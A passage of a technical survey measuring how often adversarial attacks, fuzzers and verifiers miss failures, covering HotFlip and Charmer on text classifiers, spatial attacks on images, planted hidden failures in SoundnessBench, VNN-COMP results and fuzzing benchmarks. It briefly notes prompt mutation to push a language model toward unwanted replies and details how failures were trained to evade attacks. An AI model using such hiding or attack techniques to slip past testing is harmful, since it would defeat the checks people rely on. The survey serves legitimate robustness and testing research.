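Training against HotFlip raised the review network's true accuracy under typos from 10.3% to 25.8%, but the accuracy measured with HotFlip rose by 38 points, more than twice as much. The share of reviews that HotFlip broke fell from 43.3% to 4.1%, while the share that were vulnerable but missed rose from 26.2% to 49.1%. Many of the extra misses are probably reviews that HotFlip used to break and that typos can still break, but only typos it no longer finds.

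Uesato and colleagues warned of this in general terms. Training a network against an attack lowers the risk that the attack measures, but it can lower the network's true risk by less. The attack is then no longer a useful test of that network.

The other two tasks support this less strongly. With synonyms, the miss rate rose from 10% to 21%. On news, it rose from 42% to 44%, too small a difference to mean much. Training against HotFlip on the news task reduced the failures that HotFlip found from 14.1% of articles to 5.0%, and it also reduced the failures that HotFlip missed, from 10.3% to 3.9%.

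The number of variants might explain some of the differences between tasks, since more variants give a search more chances to miss a failure. Huang and colleagues note that the gap between HotFlip and enumeration was larger for review typos than for synonyms. For the ordinary networks, the miss rate was 10% where a text had at most 5,136 variants, and about 40% on the two tasks with far more. But training doesn't change the number of variants, so this can't explain a rise from 38% to 92% on the same task. The miss rate also rose less on news, even though a news article could have about 50 times as many variants as a review with synonyms.

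Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, provide nine more comparisons. They also enumerated every variant, but allowed combinations of changes, such as swapping two neighbouring letters and replacing another with an adjacent key. To keep enumeration feasible, they allowed two changes of each kind within the first 30 or 35 characters of a news article, or one of each kind anywhere in a review. For changes to whole words in reviews, they allowed two of each kind. Their accuracies give these miss rates for HotFlip:

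| Permitted changes | Ordinary training | Random changes | Against HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: swapped and replaced letters | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| News: deleted and replaced letters | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| News: inserted and replaced letters | 71% | 64% | 79% |
| Reviews: deleted minor words, synonyms | 25% | 29% | 49% |
| Reviews: repeated words, synonyms | 23% | 14% | 51% |
| Reviews: deleted minor words, repeated words, synonyms | 31% | 28% | 60% |
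| Reviews: swapped and replaced letters | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Reviews: deleted and replaced letters | 49% | 58% | 75% |
| Reviews: inserted and replaced letters | 51% | 57% | 87% |

In all nine rows, HotFlip missed a larger share on the network trained against it. Within each row, the permitted changes are the same for every network, so the number of variants can't be the cause. The rise was between 24 and 55 points on reviews. It was again small on news, where the first row's five points could be chance because only 1.7% of articles were still vulnerable after the training. Training on random changes also raised the miss rate for letter changes in reviews, but by much less.

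After training against HotFlip, the failures it missed became more common on reviews, as in Huang and colleagues' results. On news they became much rarer, falling from 20.1% of articles to 3.3% for inserted and replaced letters. It isn't clear why training reduced these failures so much on news. The articles are longer, so one letter may matter less, and far fewer of them were vulnerable to begin with, but neither study tested these explanations separately.

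Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with a mixture of HotFlip and interval bounds. One of these networks had 87.4% accuracy on news articles, both unchanged and under HotFlip. Checking every allowed change lowered the measured accuracy to 85.5%, so 1.9% of the articles were vulnerable and HotFlip had found essentially none of them.

Checking every variant soon becomes impossible when different kinds of edits are combined. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a 300-character text has more than 20 billion variants with up to four deletions and one replaced letter.

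### Rotated and shifted images

Changes to images can also be enumerated if they are simple enough. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. Each change has only three parameters, so they could try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all.

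They compared this grid with two incomplete searches. One was PGD, which took 200 steps, adjusting the three numbers instead of the pixels. The other tried ten random combinations and kept the worst. The table gives the accuracy under each search and the miss rates if the grid is treated as complete.

| Images and training | Unaltered | PGD | Ten random tries | Grid | PGD miss rate | Random miss rate |
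|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% | 73% | 65% |
| Digits, against pixel changes | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% | 82% | 51% |
| Digits, random rotations and shifts | 99.53% | 98.78% | 98.33% | 95.79% | 80% | 68% |
| Small photographs, ordinary | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% | 67% | 19% |
| Small photographs, random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% | 87% | 68% |
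| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% | 71% | 37% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% | 100% | 54% |

PGD did worse than ten random tries on every network. On the digit network trained to resist pixel changes, accuracy was 81% under PGD but 1.2% under the grid. On the last network, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than on the unaltered images. This can happen because PGD replaces each image with a rotated and shifted one, which the network may label correctly even if it got the original wrong.

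Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images to see why gradients did so badly. As the angle and shift changed, the loss rose and fell many times, leaving low peaks where PGD could get stuck. The digits had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the uneven loss is a greater obstacle here than for pixel changes because PGD has only three numbers to vary, instead of thousands.

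Random tries don't have this problem and work well on images that are misclassified under many combinations. If a fifth of the combinations cause an error, ten tries all miss with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If only 2% do, the probability is 82%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few harmful combinations, but a substantial minority were misclassified on a fifth or more of the grid.

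Training on random rotations and shifts raised the random search's miss rate from 19% to 68% on the small photographs and from 37% to 54% on ImageNet. Training against HotFlip had a similar effect, although the search here was only ten random draws. The training is presumably less effective on images that only a few combinations of rotation and shift can break than on images that many can break, and a random search is more likely to miss those few combinations.

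The grid covers only 775 combinations, so an angle between two grid points could still cause an error. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations reduced accuracy only slightly further. The true miss rates are therefore probably a little higher than those in the table.

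### Newer attacks on text

A more recent attack misses far fewer failures than HotFlip, at least when limited to one change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, which can insert, delete or replace a character. It first tests each position in the text, usually by putting a space there, and picks the 20 positions where this raises the loss most. It then tries every character at those positions and keeps the change with the highest loss. If more changes are allowed, it repeats the process on the altered text. Charmer runs the network on each candidate, so it doesn't depend on a gradient estimate as HotFlip does.

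*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) compared the Charmer attack with enumeration, which tests every allowed edit, on small convolutional networks for classifying news, film reviews and fake news. A single edit could produce up to 33,742 variants of a sentence from a film review and 85,686 of a news article. In 12 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs, Charmer missed at most 2% of the vulnerable texts that enumeration found. On one set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 69.57% to 61.17% under Charmer and to 61.00% under enumeration.

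This doesn't show that Charmer would do as well if more edits were allowed. After its first edit, Charmer continues only from the best text it found, so it can miss a pair of edits that work only in combination. Enumeration ran out of time at two edits, so nobody knows Charmer's miss rate there. The networks' training limited how much any edit could change the output. It did not use Charmer, so the comparison can't show whether Charmer would miss more on networks trained against it.

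The 2024 study trained a film-review classifier against Charmer. The classifier was based on BERT, a language model whose commonly used version has 110 million parameters. Charmer's success rate with one edit fell from 64% to 20% of the sentences attacked. The training didn't help against an attack that replaces whole words, which succeeded on 95% of sentences both before and after. The fall to 20% could mean that most of the edits that fooled the classifier no longer worked, or it could partly mean that Charmer had become worse at finding them.

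Testing every single-letter replacement is feasible even for BERT, so enumeration could give the exact adversarial error, the share of sentences that at least one typo causes the model to mislabel. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) tested every replacement in 1,821 film-review sentences on two versions of the model, but they measured the average share of typos that left the label correct. For one version it was 94.61%, close to the 94.44% they had estimated from 500 random typos in each of 500 sentences. Random sampling works well for such an average, but the average doesn't determine the adversarial error. If 5% of typos cause an error, they could be concentrated in a few sentences or spread across all of them.

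## Networks with planted counterexamples and the limits of complete verifiers

Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained the small networks in *SoundnessBench* to contain failures so that they could test verifiers. A verifier that certifies an input with a planted failure must contain a bug. Many verifiers first run a quick attack and stop if it succeeds, so the planted failures had to escape attacks for these verifiers to attempt a proof. The networks therefore also show how much an attack can miss.

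### How to hide a failure

Each input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels picked at random. Zhou and colleagues trained each network on 20 inputs and planted a failure near ten of them. To plant a failure, they moved every number in the input up or down by at least 98% of the maximum allowed change, which was 0.2 or 0.5, and trained the network to mislabel the result. The failure therefore lies near a corner of the permitted region, which has about 34 million corners when the input has 25 numbers.

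The training minimises the sum of two losses. The first makes the network mislabel the planted point:

max(0, correct label's score − wrong label's score + 0.01)

This loss reaches zero once the wrong label leads by a margin of 0.01. A standard loss would keep widening the lead, making the failure easier for an attack to find.

The second loss is for adversarial training on all 20 inputs. In each of 5,000 passes through the data, PGD attacked every input from up to 150 starting points. The two losses conflict, and learning to resist one altered input often undid the network's resistance to earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the altered inputs from the last 300 passes and trained on all of them together.

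Both techniques were tested on one convolutional design with four combinations of budget and input size, and five networks were trained for each combination. With both techniques, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted failures stayed hidden. Without the margin, the average was at most 1.2. Keeping the altered inputs from only ten passes left no failures hidden.

### What the attacks missed

For the final test, Zhou and colleagues ran AutoAttack and PGD, the latter from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each. The networks mislabelled all 260 planted points, but the attacks found no failure near 206 of the 260 inputs. Excluding two inputs that were plain errors, the miss rate was 206/258, or 80%.

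On ten of the 26 networks, the attacks found no counterexamples. A tester who relied on these attacks would have estimated the adversarial error of those networks at 0%, when it was at least 50%.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated how far the planted failures in two networks were from the decision boundary, where the label changes. Moving each input number by an average of 0.00026 in one network and 0.00073 in the other was enough to restore the correct label. These distances are about 0.05% and 0.4% of the budgets.

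The 80% depends on choices that Zhou and colleagues made to hide the failures, so it is not a typical miss rate. For the same network design, changing only the number of passes they kept raised the average number of hidden failures from zero to as many as ten out of ten. They also trained the networks against PGD, one of the attacks in the final test, much as Huang and colleagues trained networks against HotFlip. The results also varied with the random seed. When they trained one network five times with different seeds, 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 failures stayed hidden.

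The result does show that five million PGD steps on one input, followed by AutoAttack, can find no failure even though one exists.

### Branch and bound

Many of the leading complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem whenever an incomplete verifier can't settle it. For example, if the incomplete verifier can show only that the correct label's lead over the best wrong label never falls below −0.3, the input is still undecided, so branch and bound splits the problem.

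The method then splits the problem in two, for example on one ReLU or, in some tools, on the range of an input number. It computes a lower bound on the lead for each part. If the bounds are 0.2 and −0.1, the first part is safe and only the second needs another split. If the second part's two halves have bounds of 0.1 and 0.05, the proof is complete. If the method finds a point where the lead is negative, that point is a failure and the method stops.

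*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) applies branch and bound to a budget that limits how many pixels can change, but not by how much. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The method bounds the effect of many sets at once and splits only the groups that remain undecided. Groups that can't be split any further go to a mixed-integer solver. When five pixels could change, the method verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool. Deng and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete, but only if the solver is too.

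### False proofs

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds for each input. On most networks, the tools neither found the planted failures nor certified the inputs as safe. One of the four was α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. Going by the reported percentages, when it split on units it found failures for 10 of the 206 inputs, wrongly certified another 10 and left 186 undecided. The tools also failed to decide many inputs that had no planted failures. On the simplest convolutional design, no tool certified more than 47.5% of these inputs.

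Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, certified inputs that had planted failures. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a bug in their handling of average pooling, which slides a small window across a layer's input and outputs the mean at each position. Both tools compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, whose calculation was correct only if the window moved by its own width each time. In these networks it didn't, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both tools adopted the fix.

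Marabou's 2023 version wrongly certified 29 inputs on three networks. Its developers suspect a fault in how it interacts with an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

When two verifiers agree, they may be making the same mistake. Comparing them also can't expose a wrong proof if no tool finds a counterexample. At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every case on a set of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later traced Marabou's result to a problem with an external solver.

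SoundnessBench is itself an incomplete search for bugs, so a verifier with a small enough fault could pass it. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking their bounds towards the values for the unaltered input. On four networks, the benchmark exposed the fault only when they shrank the bounds by at least 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. When they instead made the tools skip some of the parts created by splitting, the tools had to skip at least 38% to 45% of them before the benchmark exposed the fault.

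### What complete tools can handle in 2026

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, leaving 6% unsolved. It solved all 1,080 cases that came from two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Without those cases, the unsolved share rises to 9%. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers that can change | Cases | Unsolved |
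|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 38.5% |
| Residual networks, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 20% |
| Residual network, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 11.5% |
| VGG16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 | 0% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, the largest network, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 cases. Some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change. Two other sets included networks with more than 60 million parameters that took only two or five numbers as input.

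The sets aren't random samples of images either. For the vision transformers and residual networks, the proposers removed images that a basic verifier could certify. For the transformers, they also removed images where PGD had found a failure.

The competition also included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 cases on two new networks. These were the results:

| Tool | Failures found | Cases certified | Wrong answers |
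|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

The best tools did much better than in the original test, but the networks were different, so this may not reflect progress in the tools. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then an incomplete verifier, missed every planted failure that α,β-CROWN found.

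SuperSimple did much better on networks without planted failures. On the sets where it solved at least one case, excluding SoundnessBench and another artificial set, the best tool for each set found 993 failures in total. SuperSimple found 973, so it missed 2% of them. It missed none of the 662 failures in the text classifiers, and without those it missed 6%. These percentages are minimums, since complete tools often use attacks to find failures themselves and so probably report too few of the failures that attacks miss.

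Six of SuperSimple's 20 misses came from networks that predict power flows in an electricity grid. The people who proposed that set had chosen budgets and limits for which a simple PGD attack found no failure.

The other artificial set has correct answers that don't depend on any verifier. Its proposer generated 100 logic formulas, half of which can be satisfied, and turned each into a network that fails only if the formula can be satisfied. Four tools solved all 100 cases. SuperSimple found failures in 34 of the 50 failing networks, a miss rate of 32%.

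### Wrong answers and rounding

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track. Agate gave 955, largely because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it returned. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with Claude over two months, came second overall with no known wrong answers.

These counts can miss false proofs because, when tools disagree, the organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and received the top score, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the competition can't show whether ACT was right about the 77 cases that α,β-CROWN didn't prove. Marabou's proofs on the same set had turned out to be unsound in 2023, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

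Rounding can make a counterexample uncertain. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that the same altered input could violate a property on one computer but not on another. They scored the competition twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing an error of one millionth. Under the looser rule, wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 0 to 19 for the verifier NNV, because more counterexamples were accepted against properties they claimed to have proved.

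A property can hold exactly but fail once a tolerance loosens the limits slightly, so a proof and a counterexample could both be right. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the altered input to stay exactly within its limits and ran each network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if the output violates the property exactly. If the output violates it only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. The reference software also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on the computer.

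### Miss rates measured against a verifier

Undecided inputs can still leave a wide range for an attack's miss rate. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 photographs on the hardest to verify of the competition's six networks with certified training. The network labelled 85.37% of the unaltered photographs correctly. The verifier certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%, which leaves 10.76% that were definitely vulnerable. The true share could be as high as 25.09% if every photograph that timed out was also vulnerable. An attack that found failures for 10% of the photographs would therefore have a miss rate between 7% and 60%.

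Leaving out the undecided photographs would give the 7%, which is probably too low. If the verifier attacks each input before attempting a proof, one attack has already missed any failure among the undecided photographs, and another may well miss it too.

False proofs also make an attack look better than it is. In the example of the 1,000 animal photographs, the attack found 80 of the 100 vulnerable ones. If a faulty verifier certified 10 of the other 20, the tester would count only 90 vulnerable photographs and calculate a miss rate of 11% instead of 20%. Rounding can also make an attack look worse than it is, if the verifier counts a failure that doesn't occur on the computer where the network runs.

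Checking a proof is harder than checking a reported failure. Some verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, and Kaulen and colleagues want the competition to require this eventually. Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing checking method works only with a particular verifier.

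## Fuzzers tested on programs with known bugs

Fuzzers search ordinary software for bugs. Researchers can plant bugs in a program, or put back bugs that its developers once fixed, and count how many a fuzzer misses. The results matter for AI testing because researchers have applied the same methods to AI systems, for example by mutating prompts and keeping those that bring a language model closer to an unwanted reply. The miss rates below are shares of bugs, not of inputs, because thousands of inputs can trigger the same bug.

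### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, called seeds, such as small image files for a program that reads images. It picks a seed, changes it slightly, perhaps by flipping one bit, and runs the program on the result. Extra instructions in the program record which branches it takes, where a branch is one of the paths the program can follow from a decision point. If the altered file reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds the file to its seeds. Otherwise it discards the file. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file as evidence of a bug. It repeats this process, often more than a thousand times a second. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) classes this as random testing because the fuzzer doesn't analyse the program.

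Keeping the files that reach new code saves a fuzzer many guesses. Suppose triggering a bug requires four particular bytes. If the program checks them one at a time, with a branch for each, the fuzzer can keep each file that gets another byte right and move on to the next byte. It then needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in total, provided it changes the right bytes. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a file with three correct bytes reaches no more code than a file with none, so the fuzzer has to search among about 4.3 billion combinations.

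### Injected bugs

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin et al., 2016) describes a tool that plants bugs in programs automatically. The tool runs a program on a sample file and looks for bytes in the file that the program reads but hardly uses. It then picks a later function call and adds code that corrupts one of the call's arguments if those bytes hold a chosen value. To test the bug, it sets the bytes to that value and checks whether the program crashes. Between 10% and 53% of the candidate bugs passed this check, depending on the program. Each bug that passes comes with an input that triggers it, so we know a search could have found it.

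Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues planted 69 bugs, each in its own copy of a program that identifies file types. Most of the bugs depended on a four-byte number, and the researchers varied how many of its values would trigger the bug. The other ten needed one exact two-byte value and a second value that was large enough. The researchers gave a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool five hours to find each bug. Symbolic execution treats the input as unknowns, collects the conditions for following a path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them.

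| Values that trigger the bug | Bugs | Fuzzer's miss rate | Symbolic tool's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| 128 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 16,384 | 11 | 91% | 91% |
| 2.1 million | 14 | 21% | 79% |
| 268 million | 12 | 25% | 100% |
| Two-part trigger | 10 | 80% | 90% |

Overall, the fuzzer missed 67% of the bugs that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues planted, and the symbolic tool missed 91%. These averages depend on the mix of bugs. The fuzzer missed 23% of the 26 bugs with the two widest ranges and all 22 of the bugs with the narrowest ranges.

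Their second set, LAVA-M, has 2,265 bugs in four small utilities, and each bug has a single triggering value. The fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic tool found 27, with only two in common, so together the tools missed 98%. But 2,136 of the bugs were in one utility, where the fuzzer found none, and it missed 88% of the bugs in the other three.

Two newer fuzzers did far better on the same bugs. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M ten times each, for 24 hours per run. AFL++ found 936 bugs and honggfuzz found 825, while none of the other five found more than five. The miss rates were about 59% for AFL++, 64% for honggfuzz and over 99% for the rest. The paper attributes the gap to features that help a fuzzer guess exact values. Honggfuzz, for example, gets feedback on how much of a comparison already matches, so it can work towards the right value in steps.

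This makes it hard to say whether injected bugs are easier or harder to find than real ones. LAVA-M's bugs are almost impossible to find for a fuzzer without such a feature, but they may be easier than many real bugs for a fuzzer with one. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues defend their bugs as realistic because they occur throughout a program's run and the fuzzer must get through the program's own code to reach them. But the bugs are all memory errors, and the team doubts that its method could ever inject logic errors or flaws in cryptography. The injected code can also make up most of the program. In the utility with 2,136 bugs, Hazimeh and colleagues found that only 5.3% of the code still did the program's own work, and that fuzzers spent about 43% of their time in the code that checks for the bugs.

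### Real bugs put back into programs

Magma tests fuzzers on real bugs instead of invented ones. Hazimeh and colleagues took 118 bugs that developers had fixed in seven widely used programs, including image, PDF and database software, and undid the fixes in a more recent version of each program. Next to each bug they added a check that records whether the program reached the bug, meaning it ran the faulty code, and whether it triggered the bug, meaning the conditions for the fault also held.

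The seven fuzzers each ran ten times on every program, for 24 hours each time. They reached the code containing 74 bugs but triggered only 43 of them. They reached one bug within ten seconds but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. Another bug requires one specific image width out of about 4.3 billion, and that width doesn't appear in the program. A tester who measured only code coverage would have counted both places as tested within seconds or hours, whether or not the fuzzers had triggered the bugs.

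A fuzzer can also trigger a bug without detecting it. One of the 118 bugs makes a program return two different results for the same image without crashing. Magma's check can record this bug, but a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss it.

The miss rate is uncertain because some of the 118 bugs may be impossible to trigger in the newer code. Hazimeh and colleagues had triggering inputs for only 54 of them. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version with 127 bugs in nine programs. Three fuzzers together triggered 43 of those bugs in 24 hours. The table gives each miss rate twice, first counting only the bugs with a known triggering input and then counting every bug. For the updated version, the first rate counts only the 43 bugs that the fuzzers triggered.

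| Version and fuzzer | Bugs triggered | Miss rate, confirmed bugs only | Miss rate, all bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, all seven together | 43 | 20% | 64% |
| 2020, best single fuzzer | 37 | 31% | 69% |
| Updated, AFL++ | 40 | 7% | 69% |
| Updated, Honggfuzz | 28 | 35% | 78% |
| Updated, libFuzzer | 10 | 77% | 92% |

The lower figures are probably too low. In 2020, Hazimeh and colleagues took triggering inputs from public bug reports where they could and ran fuzzers to produce the rest, so a bug that no fuzzer can find is less likely to be among the 54. The updated version contains only the 43 bugs that the three fuzzers found, and so none that all three missed.

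The higher figures are probably too high. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) took 32 of Magma's bugs that had public triggering inputs and reintroduced them by undoing only the fixes. In program versions close to the ones Magma first used, 24 of the inputs still triggered their bugs, but in the latest versions only 17 did. Undoing further code changes made nine of the other 15 bugs triggerable again. If three quarters of the original 118 bugs could be triggered, as with those 24 of 32, the seven fuzzers together missed about half of the triggerable bugs. This estimate is rough because different inputs might trigger some of the bugs that seemed impossible to trigger.

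The same problem affects injected bugs that come without a triggering input. *In the Magma chamber* describes FixReverter, a tool that injects bugs by removing common kinds of safety check. It put about 8,000 bugs into ten programs, and five fuzzers triggered 8% of them. The miss rate is 92% if every removed check created a real bug, but the tool doesn't verify this.

### Test generators compared with model checkers

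A model checker is the nearest equivalent in ordinary software to a complete verifier for neural networks. It checks a program's possible executions for a specified error, but often reaches no verdict within a time limit. Test generators, including fuzzers, only try to find inputs that cause the error.

*Software Verification* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2017) tested six test generators and four model checkers on 5,693 C programs, and the best model checker found more bugs than the best test generator. By 2023, the best test generator found more. *Six Years Later* (Beyer and Lemberger, 2024) combined the 2023 results of two competitions, Test-Comp for test generators and SV-COMP for model checkers, on 1,173 programs that each had a known bug. Every tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. The last column of the table leaves out 494 programs derived from hardware designs, on which most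 tools did badly.

| Tool | Type | Bugs found | Miss rate | Without hardware designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFuzz | Test generator | 964 | 18% | 5% |
| FuSeBMC | Test generator | 939 | 20% | 4% |
| Klee | Test generator | 541 | 54% | 20% |
| PRTest, random inputs | Test generator | 293 | 75% | 65% |
| PeSCo | Model checker | 667 | 43% | 18% |
| All tools together | Both | 1,007 | 14% | 2% |

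VeriFuzz missed 18% of the known bugs but only 4% of the bugs that at least one tool found. A tester who had no list of known bugs and counted only those the tools found would therefore have estimated VeriFuzz's miss rate at about a quarter of its actual value.

The two best test generators combine fuzzing with bounded model checking, which examines every execution up to a certain length. This helps explain why running more tools now adds little, though the tools complemented each other well in 2017. The developers knew the test programs in advance and could tune their tools to them, so miss rates on unfamiliar software are probably higher.

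A tool's goal can matter as much as its search method. Klee found 541 bugs in the 679 programs that weren't hardware designs when its task was to reach the error, but its tests exposed only 285 when its task was to cover as many branches as possible. The change in goal raised Klee's miss rate from 20% to 58% and FuSeBMC's from 4% to 13%.

Some of the model checkers' reported bugs are also less certain. The competition counted a bug as found if a separate tool confirmed the report, but this tool didn't have to run the program. A tool that turned the reports into inputs and ran the program on them confirmed only 475 of PeSCo's 667. If only those count, PeSCo's miss rate is 60%, although some of the other reports may describe real bugs but leave out an input value.

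### Longer runs and luck

Fuzzing is random, so two runs of one fuzzer on the same program can find different bugs. As with random restarts of PGD, several runs together usually miss fewer bugs than a single run. Magma's totals come from ten runs of each fuzzer, so a single run would probably miss more bugs than those totals show.

A small difference between two fuzzers' average counts may be due to chance. On most of Magma's programs, Hazimeh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between AFL and three fuzzers derived from it.

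The length of a run can even change which fuzzer looks better. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems with every evaluation. Trail of Bits' *How to Spot Good Fuzzing Research* (2018) reports that 11 of those papers stopped their runs before five or six hours. In one of Klees and colleagues' own tests, AFL led a variant called AFLFast after six hours but trailed it after 24. In longer runs by Hazimeh and colleagues, honggfuzz triggered bugs faster during the first day, but over seven days MOPT-AFL triggered 11 more that honggfuzz never did.

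These problems persisted after 2018. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) analysed 150 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and found that researchers often ignored the guidelines for evaluating fuzzers.

### Why the next bug costs more

A longer run finds more bugs, but with rapidly diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that a fuzzer must generate exponentially more inputs to find linearly more bugs in the same time. Finding the same bugs faster requires far fewer extra machines, since doubling the number of machines halves the time.

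A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten bugs. A random input triggers the first with a chance of 1 in 10, the second with a chance of 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 10 billion for the tenth. Adding up each bug's chance of turning up at least once gives:

| Inputs | Expected bugs found | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 | 43% |
| 10 million | 6.7 | 33% |
| 100 million | 7.7 | 23% |
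| 1 billion | 8.7 | 13% |

Finding each extra bug takes ten times as many inputs as finding the last. After a million inputs, 43% of the bugs remain unfound, but the chance that the next random input triggers one of them is only about 1 in 2 million. That probability doesn't apply to someone who looks for the bugs in another way, such as by reading the code.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding new bugs with 25,000 machines running for a month. It then uses 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, and finds five more. If the number of machines needed rises by the same factor for each new bug, that factor is the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5. The first new bug would then take about 63,000 machines in total, the fifth 2.5 million and a sixth 6.3 million.

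Böhme and Falk's evidence comes from two popular fuzzers and almost 300 programs. They simulated extra machines by recording when each fuzzer made its discoveries and dividing the times, so that a discovery after eight hours on one machine counts as a discovery after one hour on eight. This assumes that the machines share their finds instantly, so in practice more machines would be needed. For bugs, as opposed to newly reached code, the clearest evidence comes from 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. In simulations with up to 256 times as many machines, a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for at least 97% of the variation. The imagined Google case starts from a far larger search, where nobody has tested whether the same line holds. It can't hold forever, because a program has a finite number of bugs.

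A long spell without new bugs is therefore weak evidence that few are left. In the ten-bug example, a tester who went from 100 million inputs to 200 million would expect to find only 0.3 more bugs, although 2.3 remain.

### Old bugs that AI systems found in 2026

AI systems have recently found many bugs in software that fuzzers had tested for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its language model Claude Mythos Preview to search for them. The model reads a program's source code, looks for likely weaknesses, and runs the program to check. It found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library so heavily fuzzed that researchers have written whole papers about it. The bug is triggered only by a frame with far more separate parts than frames in real videos have, so a fuzzer that makes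 small changes to ordinary videos is presumably very unlikely to find it. The model also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during a set of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues also ran Anthropic's models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels, and a few more serious ones. The earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused at most about 275 crashes at those two levels. Each earlier model therefore missed at least 54% of the entry points where such a crash was possible.

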